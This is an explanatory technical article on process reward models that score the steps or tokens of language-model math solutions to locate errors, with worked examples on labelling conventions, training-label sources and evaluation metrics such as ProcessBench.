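# Token-Level Process Reward Models for Locating Errors in a Response

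## What does a process reward model score, and how is its error-finding measured?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores the parts of a response as well as the whole. The response is usually a large language model's written solution to a problem. The scores typically run from 0 to 1, with one for each line of working or, in the finest-grained versions, one for each word or word fragment. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole response. Researchers first built both kinds to pick the best of many candidate answers and to train language models. Because a PRM scores specific parts of a response, a low score can also show a reader where an error is likely. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where people can check each line.

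### Tokens, steps, spans and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A span is any unbroken run of tokens. A step is a stretch of a response that counts as one move in the reasoning, often a line or a sentence, and a prefix is the question together with the response up to a given point. Tokens have fixed boundaries and steps do not. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give this as a reason to score tokens: free-form answers often have no clear line between one step and the next. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for false or unsupported content in a model's output, and these authors extend it to faulty reasoning.)

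The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes next-token probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "20 − 12 =" the model gives "8" a probability of 0.7, "6" a probability of 0.2 and a third token 0.1. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out these probabilities are. Here it is about 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if "8" had a probability of 1, and about 1.58 bits if the three tokens were equally likely.

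The same probabilities can be used to judge a step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) places a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and takes the probability the language model assigns to each sign at that point. The step's score is the probability of the plus sign after the two are rescaled to add up to 1.

### Origin

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of reward model on grade-school word problems, with human labels on 1,560 solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used far more human labels, covering about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to harder mathematics problems. Its PRM then chose among many sampled solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice had the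 right final answer 78.2% of the time, well ahead of both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that step labels show where the mistake in a wrong solution is, while a label on the final answer shows only that there is one.

### An example, and two things its scores could mean

Ana buys 4 pens at $3 each, pays with $20 and gives away half her change. How much does she keep? The change is $8, so the answer is $4. A model responds as follows, and a PRM scores each step. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

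| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 20 − 12 = 6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Half of 6 is 3 | 0.40 |
| 4 | She keeps 3 | 0.35 |

The 0.15 on step 2 could mean two things. It may be the estimated chance that the step is correct, which is how Gadetsky and colleagues define a PRM score, though they note that other researchers define it differently. Or it may be a success probability, the chance that a continuation from this prefix reaches the correct final answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses this second definition and computes each step's score without access to later steps. *AgentPRM* (2025) also uses it, for models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, where what matters is whether an action brings the goal closer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) would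 reserve the name PRM for models that judge correctness and call the others value models.

Both readings give step 2 a low score, but they differ when a step is true but useless. Suppose the response had continued after step 1 with "A dollar is 20 nickels". This is true, so its correctness score should stay near 1. A weak model that has to continue from there may confuse the 20 nickels with the 20 dollars, and its chance of reaching $4 might fall from 0.9 to 0.8. A strong model would ignore the remark, and its chance would not change. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a step that merely restates the question, which leaves a very capable model's success probability about the same. A success probability therefore depends on which model writes the continuations.

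Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, inserted more than 20,000 true but superfluous steps into solutions to grade-school problems, including duplicates, circular restatements and irrelevant remarks. They found that PRMs built to judge validity largely failed to penalise these steps. Lee and Yu call this a blind spot, which it is if the score is supposed to measure usefulness. But it is the right behaviour for finding errors, because penalising a true step would direct the reader to a place where there is no error.

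The readings also disagree in the opposite case, when a step is false but the right answer can still be reached. A model that wrote "20 − 12 = 6" might recheck the subtraction on the next line and still arrive at $4. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of the responses with at least one step unfaithful to that text still ended in the correct answer. In some, the model corrected itself later, and in others it relied on remembered knowledge that happened to agree with the expected answer.

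Scores often mix correctness with progress. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step "positive" only if it was correct and made progress, and "neutral" if it was correct but made no progress. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first "major mistake", which could be a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. The choice of labels affects how well a PRM locates errors. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on labels from sampled continuations were worse at identifying the faulty step than a PRM trained on human step labels.

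### Are steps 3 and 4 errors too?

Step 3 correctly calculates half of 6 as 3, but its starting point is false. Researchers label such steps in several incompatible ways.

The annotation guide of *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, counts any step that relies on an earlier wrong step as incorrect, even if its own computation is right. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are all errors under this rule. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. Step 2 is a "native" error, wrong in itself, while steps 3 and 4 are "accumulation" errors, valid in isolation but built on a false premise. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) is more lenient and counts a later step as wrong only if it uses the earlier error to move the reasoning forward. Step 3 does this and step 4 gives the wrong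 answer, so both are wrong, but a line that only repeated "her change is $6" would not be counted as wrong.

Another solution is to label prefixes instead of single steps. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) label a prefix wrong once it contains an error, and no later step can make it right. By that definition, the PRM is wrong to raise its score from 0.15 to 0.40 between steps 2 and 3, because the longer prefix still contains the bad subtraction. The scores don't fit well as chances of success either, because by step 4 the response is already set to end at $3 and its chance of ending at $4 should be close to zero. The 0.40 and 0.35 look most like a compromise between crediting the sound arithmetic and penalizing the false premise.

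All of these conventions place the earliest error at step 2, and many researchers locate only that error. Lightman and colleagues labeled steps only up to the first incorrect one. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also deletes everything after the first error from the data.

The first step with an error is not always the one that made the answer wrong, though. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions, gives an example in its annotation rules. In step 2, a solution misstates the height from which a body falls, then uses that wrong height consistently, but a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical result. The correct label is step 2. Under the same rules, an irrelevant statement is an error if it is false, whether or not it affects the result, but not if it is true.

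### Measures for flagged tokens and spans

A flag marks a token, step or span as a likely error. Usually, anything that scores below a set threshold gets a flag. For example, a threshold of 0.5 flags steps 2, 3 and 4 of the pens response.

Precision, recall and F1 compare the PRM's flags with the human labels. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that were flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. If the PRM flags steps 2, 3 and 4 but only step 2 counts as an error, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. If steps 3 and 4 also count as errors, all three measures are 1. The PRM is the same in both cases, so a published F1 is hard to interpret without knowing the labelling convention.

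The same formulas apply to tokens. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) points out that plain accuracy would be misleading for tokens because most are correct, so a detector that never flags anything would be right about nearly all of them.

Scoring spans also requires a rule for when a flag and a human mark refer to the same error. Many papers use intersection over union (IoU), which *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) computes as the number of characters in both the flag and the mark, divided by the number in either. Some also set a minimum IoU. For example, *ToolHACE* (2026) counts a flagged span as correct only if its IoU with a marked span exceeds 0.75. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports results under a strict rule that requires identical boundaries and a loose one that accepts an overlap of a single token. *Enoki* (2026) uses Span Coverage F1, where a flag is correct if it lies wholly inside a marked span, and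 a marked span is found if it contains at least one flag.

These rules can give opposite results for the same flag. We treat step 2, "20 − 12 = 6", as five tokens and measure IoU in tokens for simplicity.

| Measure | Flag on "6", human mark on the whole step | Flag on the whole step, human mark on "6" |
|---|---|---|
| Token precision | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Token recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Token F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
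| IoU | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Span F1, identical boundaries | 0 | 0 |
| Span F1, IoU above 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Span F1, any overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 0 |

The case in the left-hand column, a flag narrower than the mark, is a problem for token-level scoring, which is meant to be narrow. *Enoki* reports a summary that had swapped one company for another. The detector flagged only the wrong name, "Waze", but the human mark covered the whole 118-character sentence, so the IoU was minimal. Span Coverage F1 fixes this but, as the right-hand column shows, heavily penalizes any flag wider than the mark. Token F1 and IoU always rise and fall together for a given flag and mark, so it hardly matters which one a paper reports. *Mycelium* (2026) points out that both pool all the marked text and largely ignore how it divides into separate errors. A detector that finds one long error and misses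 three short ones can therefore still score well.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty token gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC requires a graded score for every token. *SHAM-Bench* does not use it because several of the systems it compares return only a list of spans.

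AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 tokens are faulty, and a detector ranks 50 sound tokens first and the 10 faulty ones next, its AUROC is 940/990, or about 0.95. But a reader working down the list would meet 50 false alarms before the first real error. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is about 0.10 for the same ranking, so it better reflects what the reader would experience.

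### First-error accuracy and the ProcessBench score

When the target is the first-error step, the simplest measure is exact accuracy, the share of faulty solutions for which the model identifies the right step. This doesn't measure false alarms on correct solutions. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses 3,400 solutions, some faulty and some fault-free, in which human experts located the earliest error. For each solution, a model must either identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none. A PRM's answer is the first step whose score falls below the threshold. In the pens response, a threshold of 0.5 gives step 2, regardless of the scores of steps 3 and 4. At a threshold of 0.1, the PRM would find no error in the response.

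The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, *a* on the faulty solutions and *b* on the fault-free ones:

score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The benchmark calls this score F1, although it combines two accuracies rather than precision and recall. Math-Shepherd, an early PRM, identified the erroneous step in 18.0% of the faulty solutions in the MATH portion of the test and correctly passed 82.0% of the fault-free ones. Its score is 2 × 18.0 × 82.0 / (18.0 + 82.0) = 29.5. An ordinary average would be 50, which would obscure the fact that the model missed or misplaced the error in more than four out of five faulty solutions.

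A model that flags every step always names step 1 as the first error. It is right about solutions whose first step is wrong, so *a* may be well above zero. But it never passes a fault-free solution, so *b* is 0, which makes the product *ab* and the score 0 too. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to look for errors in grade-school problems, came close to this behavior in one setting. It located 28.0% of the first errors, passed none of the fault-free solutions and scored 0. A model that never flags anything also scores 0, because *a* is 0. Token or step F1 computed on faulty responses alone does not give a model that flags everything a score of 0. If the model flags all four steps of the pens response and only step 2 counts as wrong, its F1 is 0.40.

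Near misses get no credit under this strict scoring. If a PRM picked step 3 in the pens response, it would point the reader to a step only one line away from the bad subtraction, but ProcessBench would score that answer the same as finding no error.

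## How does a model learn to score each step?

Most PRMs that score steps start out as ordinary language models. The developer puts a marker after each step of a solution and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a small network. At each marker, this network outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to bring these numbers close to the labels for the steps. PRMs differ mainly in where the labels come from, and this strongly affects how well they locate errors.

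### From marker to score

Zhang and colleagues split solutions into steps at blank lines and took each step's score from its last token, while Gadetsky and colleagues inserted a special token as the marker. The model processes the whole solution in one pass. At each marker it computes a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the small network turns this vector into the probability that the step is correct. Language models process text from left to right, so the vector depends only on the question and the steps up to the marker. In the pens response, for example, step 3 cannot affect the score of step 2.

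During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how far each score is from its label:

loss = −[*y* ln *r* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *r*)]

Here *r* is the score, and *y* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one. Step 2 of the pens response is faulty, so its loss is −ln(1 − *r*). A score of 0.15 gives a loss of 0.16, and a score of 0.90 would give 2.30. If an annotator had wrongly marked step 2 as correct, the score of 0.15 would have a loss of 1.90, and training would raise the score.

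### Why the labels stop at the first error

Developers usually train only on the steps up to and including the first error. Zhang and colleagues deleted all later steps, reasoning that their validity no longer matters and that labels for them might confuse the model. If the 6 comes from an earlier error, "Half of 6 is 3" is correct under one labelling convention and wrong under another, so training on its label would teach the PRM the convention as much as how to recognise errors.

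Stopping there also gives the scores a useful interpretation. Gadetsky and colleagues write the probability that the first error is at step *j* as the probability that every earlier step is correct, multiplied by the probability that step *j* is not. With the scores of the pens response, this gives:

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Step 2 | 0.98 × 0.85 | 0.83 |
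| Step 3 | 0.98 × 0.15 × 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Step 4 | 0.98 × 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.65 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.98 × 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.35 | 0.02 |

Reducing the total cross-entropy loss on steps 1 and 2 is the same as raising the 0.83. Steps 3 and 4 don't appear in that calculation, so they need no labels.

The drawback is that the training data then contain very little about what happens after an error, including cases where a later step corrects it. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found so few examples of such corrections in public data that they had another language model label about 10,000 pairs of steps. A developer can also keep the later steps and label them all faulty, as Jia and colleagues did for one of their comparison models.

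### Human labels

Human labels usually come from PRM800K, a data set that Lightman and colleagues built. Zhang and colleagues used about 264,000 of its samples to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. The resulting PRM averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, a convenient reference point because several other groups started from the same model.

ProcessBench has four portions: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). The human-labelled solutions all came from MATH problems, but the PRM still did fairly well on harder ones, scoring 50.7 on OlympiadBench and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. It passed at least 86% of the error-free solutions in every portion, but located only 53% of the first errors in GSM8K and 30% in Omni-MATH.

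Human labels therefore don't guarantee a good PRM. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Math-Shepherd* that these differ from the solutions of the smaller open models they wanted to check.

### Labels from rollouts

Shao and colleagues used no human labels. For each step, a language model called the completer wrote eight rollouts, and a program compared their final answers with the known correct answer. The step's "soft" label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions.

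These labels estimate a success probability, so they can mark a sound step as faulty or a faulty step as correct. Suppose a step is sound, but the problem is so hard that only 20% of rollouts succeed. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and the step is then labelled faulty. Now suppose a step is faulty, but the completer corrects the mistake and succeeds in 10% of rollouts. At least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57, so the step is more likely than not to be labelled correct.

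| Rollouts per step | Sound step labelled faulty (20% succeed) | Faulty step labelled correct (10% recover) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

More rollouts reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second. Results from Shao and colleagues, who labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, fit this pattern. With four rollouts and their largest completer, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps, but accuracy fell as they added rollouts. Requiring more than one success before calling a step correct does not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found that their PRMs got worse as they raised this threshold.

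A strong completer is more likely to recover from a wrong step. If even one rollout recovers from "20 − 12 = 6", step 2 gets a label of 1. If no rollout then recovers after "Half of 6 is 3", step 3 gets the first 0, and the PRM learns to place the error one step too late.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern by comparing rollout labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on questions the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen completers, labels that placed it too late were mostly on questions they usually solved. Many of the late labels were off by only a step or two.

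The effect on a trained PRM depends on how hard the problems are. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7B model on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels. It beat the PRM trained on human labels on GSM8K, 74.0 to 68.2, but scored 19.8 against 44.3 on Omni-MATH. It also flagged an error in 46% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if many correct steps in hard problems had been followed by eight failed rollouts.

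Errors that leave the final answer correct are especially hard to learn from rollouts. ProcessBench includes solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over the benchmark's four portions, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the faulty step in only 3.8% of these solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels located it in 38.2%.

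A developer who tests a PRM only by having it choose among candidate answers won't see any of this. In that test, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own rollout labels picked a correct answer from eight candidates 65.9% of the time, slightly more often than the one trained on human labels (64.9%).

### Labels from a judge model

A developer can also prompt a large language model to check each step. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model about ten times the size of the PRM, judge the same 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on these labels scored lower than the rollout version on GSM8K (60.9) but about twice as high on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. It passed at least 94% of fault-free solutions in every portion, but it found only 22% of the first errors in Omni-MATH.

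Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods. They kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step or both found no error. About 40% of the solutions met this condition. A PRM trained on this smaller set performed about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

They then applied the same filter to 3 million solutions, which left 1.5 million. The 7B model they trained on these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5, well above the PRM trained on human labels and above the judge, which scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors directly. Because the new PRM had nearly six times as many training samples, its higher score does not show that filtered labels are better than human ones. But it does mean that a developer with enough computing power can do without human step labels.

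Soft and hard labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels make it harder for the PRM to learn to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, since a correct step gets a label below 1 whenever some of its rollouts fail.

### SCAN: correcting rollout labels without a judge

Ding and colleagues designed SCAN to clean up rollout labels without a larger model. It first measures the completer's "self-confidence" on each question, which is the share of its fresh answers that are right.

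The method first uses self-confidence to choose solutions. If the completer usually solves a question, its solutions with the right final answer go into the training set as fault-free, without step-by-step checking. Only the wrong solutions to such questions get rollouts. This saves a lot of computing, since running eight rollouts for each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. Ding and colleagues estimate that the method needs 6% of the computing used by ordinary rollout labelling, partly because a model with only 1.5 billion parameters could do the labelling.

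The second use is to adjust the labels. SCAN finds the first step from which every rollout fails. For the two steps before it, where the true error may well be, it replaces the hard label with

label = min(*c* / *s*, 1)

where *c* is the share of successful rollouts from that step and *s* is the self-confidence. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

Suppose the completer solves the pens problem 80% of the time. Of the eight rollouts from each step, six succeed after step 1, two after step 2 and none after step 3. Hard labels would be 1, 1 and 0, which puts the error at step 3. SCAN divides each success rate by 0.8, giving labels of 0.94, 0.31 and 0. The label for step 1 stays high because a 75% success rate is normal for this completer, while the low label for step 2 suggests that something went wrong there.

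Ding and colleagues trained their SCAN model, a PRM, on 197,000 samples without human step labels. Its average on ProcessBench was slightly higher than that of a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The SCAN model located more first errors in every portion of the benchmark, for example 44% against 36% in OlympiadBench. But it also flagged an error in 52% of the fault-free OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 13% for the PRM800K model. A reader who has to check every flag might well prefer the PRM800K model.

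The benefit of SCAN also seems to depend on the data. Jia and colleagues applied its label correction to the older Math-Shepherd solutions, with a different completer, and got an average of 29.1, compared with 27.8 for plain rollout labels on the same solutions.

### The weakest link: one label for the whole response

Jia and colleagues train their PRM with even less information, using no rollouts and only one label per response for whether the final answer is right. Implicit rewards, which are computed from the token probabilities of two models, can also be trained this way.

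Under the rule that a prefix stays faulty once an error has entered it, a response is faulty if any of its prefixes is. At each marker, the PRM outputs *p*, the probability that the prefix contains an error. Training has to combine these probabilities into one number to compare with the response's label.

Taking the largest *p* would follow the rule exactly, but it failed when Jia and colleagues tried it. The last prefix is the whole response, so the model could fit the labels with its last score alone. Its error probabilities stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted average in which higher probabilities get more weight:

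combined score = Σ *wₜpₜ*, with *wₜ* = exp(*pₜ*/α) / Σⱼ exp(*pⱼ*/α)

Lowering the temperature α gives the highest probabilities more weight in the combined score. Suppose the error probabilities for the pens response are 0.02, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.65. Their plain average is 0.53 and their maximum is 0.85. The combined score is 0.61 when α is 1 and 0.76 when α is 0.2. Every prefix keeps some weight, so training affects every score.

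This can locate errors because different responses share steps. "4 × 3 = 12" appears in both right and wrong solutions, and the right ones lower its error probability. "20 − 12 = 6" appears almost only in wrong solutions, so its error probability stays high. Jia and colleagues prove that, if α is small enough, the expected loss is lowest when every prefix has its true label. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often sound prefixes occur in faulty responses than in sound ones. It also assumes that each response's label is accurate, which it isn't when flawed reasoning leads to the right answer.

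The 7B version trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions averaged 40.2, compared with 27.8 for rollout labels on the same solutions and 32.5 for implicit rewards. It was still 16 points below the PRM trained on human labels. Jia and colleagues did use human labels in a small way, because they chose α by its score on the human-labeled MATH portion of ProcessBench.

One experiment tested how much of the loss came from not knowing where the errors were by reducing the PRM800K labels for each solution to a single label, error or no error. A 4B model trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to an otherwise identical model trained on all the step labels. In the same comparison on questions from 14 fields, including law and physics, the gap was 3.4 points. So a PRM can learn to find most of the error locations without step labels if the response labels are accurate. However, someone still had to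 check the steps to produce those response labels.

Right answers reached by faulty reasoning may explain less of the 16-point gap than expected. When Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the sound solutions with faulty ones still labelled as correct, the 4B model's score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

### Reasoning state propagation: errors that can be repaired

The weakest-link rule has no place for a solution that corrects itself. Gan and colleagues drop the rule and treat the reasoning after each step as either valid or invalid, where "invalid" means that it contains an unresolved error. For each step, their PRM estimates a break probability *b*, the chance that the step makes valid reasoning invalid, and a repair probability *r*, the chance that it makes invalid reasoning valid again. If *v* is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

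*v*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *v*)*r*

Suppose the pens response has a validity of 0.15 after the bad subtraction. If step 3 is "Half of 6 is 3", with a break probability of 0.10 and a repair probability of 0.05, validity rises only to 0.18. If step 3 is instead "Wait, 20 − 12 is 8", with a repair probability of 0.90, validity rises to 0.90. We can still locate the error, because the score fell below 0.5 at step 2.

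Each step's validity depends on the validity of the step before it, so a label for the final answer can also train the break and repair probabilities of earlier steps. Gan and colleagues trained a 4B model on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger number of solutions labelled only for their final answers. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for an ordinary step-scoring PRM in the same set-up but without the final-answer labels.

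| Version of the method | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 65.8 |
| No repair probability | 64.5 |
| Final-answer labels do not train earlier steps | 61.8 |
| Human step labels only | 58.3 |
| Final-answer labels only | 56.2 |

Removing the human step labels lowers the score by 9.6 points, to 56.2. That is still high for a PRM trained on final answers alone, but the creators of the final-answer labels had used a 72B reward model to filter out doubtful solutions.

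The repair probability itself adds only 1.3 points, perhaps because ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find the first error. The link between steps is also weaker than the name "propagation" suggests. Gan and colleagues measured how much the validity after a step depends on the validity before it, and found a median of 0.09 on a scale where 1 means that validity carries over completely. In practice, the trained model mostly evaluates the state of the reasoning anew at each step.

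### Unsupervised PRMs

Gadetsky and colleagues use no step labels and no correct answers. They rely on the plus and minus signs described earlier. To test whether the first error is at step *j*, they put a plus after each earlier step and a minus after step *j*, then add up the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to these signs:

*S*(*j*) = log *p*ⱼ⁻ + Σₜ﹤ⱼ log *p*ₜ⁺

In the no-error case, every step gets a plus and the first term disappears. The position with the highest *S* is the best guess. *S* is the logarithm of the first-error probability calculated above, with the probabilities of the signs in place of a trained PRM's scores. If the language model gave the plus signs the same probabilities as the scores in the pens example, *S* would be −0.18 for step 2 and −2.43 for the runner-up, step 3.

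The formula gets an average ProcessBench score of about 37 when used directly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To improve on this, Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the signs on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. They then train a PRM by reinforcement learning. The PRM proposes where the first error is in each solution, and training makes proposals more likely if they give the whole group a high score. Giving every solution the same answer, such as "no error", looks consistent and can also score highly, so they penalize groups in which more than about three-quarters of the answers are either "step 1" or "no error".

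The trained PRM scores each solution on its own and averages about 48, roughly 8 points below the 7B PRM trained on human labels. The comparison is rough because the two started from different models. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors. When choosing among eight answers, it matched an otherwise identical PRM trained on the human labels, 60.1% to 60.0%.

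### Current scores, and the cost of doing without human labels

The six PRMs below all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so the differences come mostly from the labels and the amount of data.

| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench average | Difference from human labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | −16.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
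| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | −10.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Final answers, weakest link | 445,000 | 40.2 | −16.3 | Jia and colleagues |
| Rollouts corrected by SCAN | 197,000 | 59.1 | +2.6 | Ding and colleagues |
| Rollouts and judge in agreement | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | +17.0 | Zhang and colleagues |

Differences of two or three points between papers mean little. Gan and colleagues retested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and got 70.5 instead of 73.5, with most of the drop in the MATH portion. The model still had the highest score in their 2026 comparison, more than a year and a half after its release. UniversalPRM-7B, which also learned from a large judge model, scored 74.3 in the comparison by Ding and colleagues, and the 72B version of Zhang and colleagues' PRM scored 78.3.

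Prompted critics, which are language models asked to find the first error, have done even better. In Zhang and colleagues' January 2025 tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so 87.9 is best treated as a minimum for what a prompted critic can do in late 2026. A small PRM needs much less compute, because it scores every step in a single pass instead of writing out a critique.

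## How can single tokens be scored without token labels?

A step can contain dozens of tokens, and its score does not show which of them are wrong. A developer could train a detector on text in which people have marked the wrong words, as a later section describes, but such text is scarce. Three other methods produce token scores from labels for whole responses or steps. The implicit reward method compares the probabilities that two language models give each token. Temporally coherent reward modelling trains an ordinary reward model to give a usable score after every token. Attribution estimates how much each token affected a trained PRM's score.

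Each method scores every token, but the token with the lowest score isn't necessarily where the error is. Many of the published tests measure other things, such as how well the scores help to choose among answers, rather than how well they locate errors.

### Implicit rewards

An implicit reward requires two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed while the developer trains the other. The reward for token *t* is

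*rₜ* = β ln(π / π_ref)

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the token, π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β is a scaling constant. Suppose that after "20 − 12 =" the reference model gives the wrong token "6" a probability of 0.10, and the trained model gives it 0.02. With β = 0.1, the reward is 0.1 × ln(0.02/0.10) = −0.161.

The reward is negative because training made the token less likely. If both models gave "6" a probability of 0.10, its reward would be 0, even though the token would be just as wrong. An implicit reward therefore measures how training changed a token's probability, not the probability itself.

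The formula comes from reinforcement learning. A developer who trains a language model this way usually wants a high reward *R* without too much drift from the reference model. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. The best possible model under this objective gives each response *y* the probability

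π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives the form that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, use as their starting point:

*R*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)) + β ln *Z*

*Z* is the same for every response to a given question, so the log ratio ranks those responses just as the reward does.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, reversed the procedure. They define the reward of a response as β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) and then train π until this number predicts whether the final answer is right. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum:

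*R*(*y*) = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r_T*

The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), converts this sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss between that number and a single label for the response. Developers train outcome reward models this way, and the token scores are a by-product. Yuan and colleagues also trained versions on pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

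### Why a partial sum can be read as a value

In reinforcement learning, the value of a position is the reward that one can expect from there. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total *qₜ* = *r*₁ + … + *rₜ* is a value of this kind:

*qₜ* = β ln E[e^(*R*(*y*)/β)]

Here E is the average over all continuations the reference model might write from the prefix. The proof starts from the fact that e^(*R*/β) is the product of the ratios π/π_ref for all tokens in the response. The ratios up to token *t* are fixed. For each later token, averaging over the reference model's choices multiplies each possible token's ratio by π_ref, which leaves π. Since π sums to 1 over the vocabulary, the later tokens contribute a factor of 1, and only the running total remains.

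We can check this for one token after "20 − 12 =":

| Next token | π_ref | π | Reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 0.85 | 0.93 | +0.009 |
| "6" | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.161 |
| Any other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The average ratio is 0.85 × (0.93/0.85) + 0.10 × (0.02/0.10) + 0.05 × 1 = 0.93 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 1. Its logarithm is 0, so the value before the token equals the running total. Writing "6" lowers the value by 0.161. The reference model already gives "8" a probability of 0.85, so the reward for "8" cannot exceed 0.1 × ln(1/0.85) = 0.016, while the penalty for "6" has no limit.

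The average in the formula gives extra weight to high-reward continuations. As β approaches 0, the value approaches the reward of the best continuation, and as β grows, it approaches the plain average. Yuan and colleagues compare these extremes to hard and soft rollout labels, respectively. They argue that an implicit reward, which lies between the two, may avoid the overestimates of hard labels and the underestimates of soft ones.

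The proof holds for any two language models, even a pair that no one has trained to judge anything, because the *R* in the formula is the implicit reward, not the true outcome. So a running total tracks the chance of a right answer only if the implicit reward is accurate for the possible continuations of that prefix, almost none of which appear in the training data.

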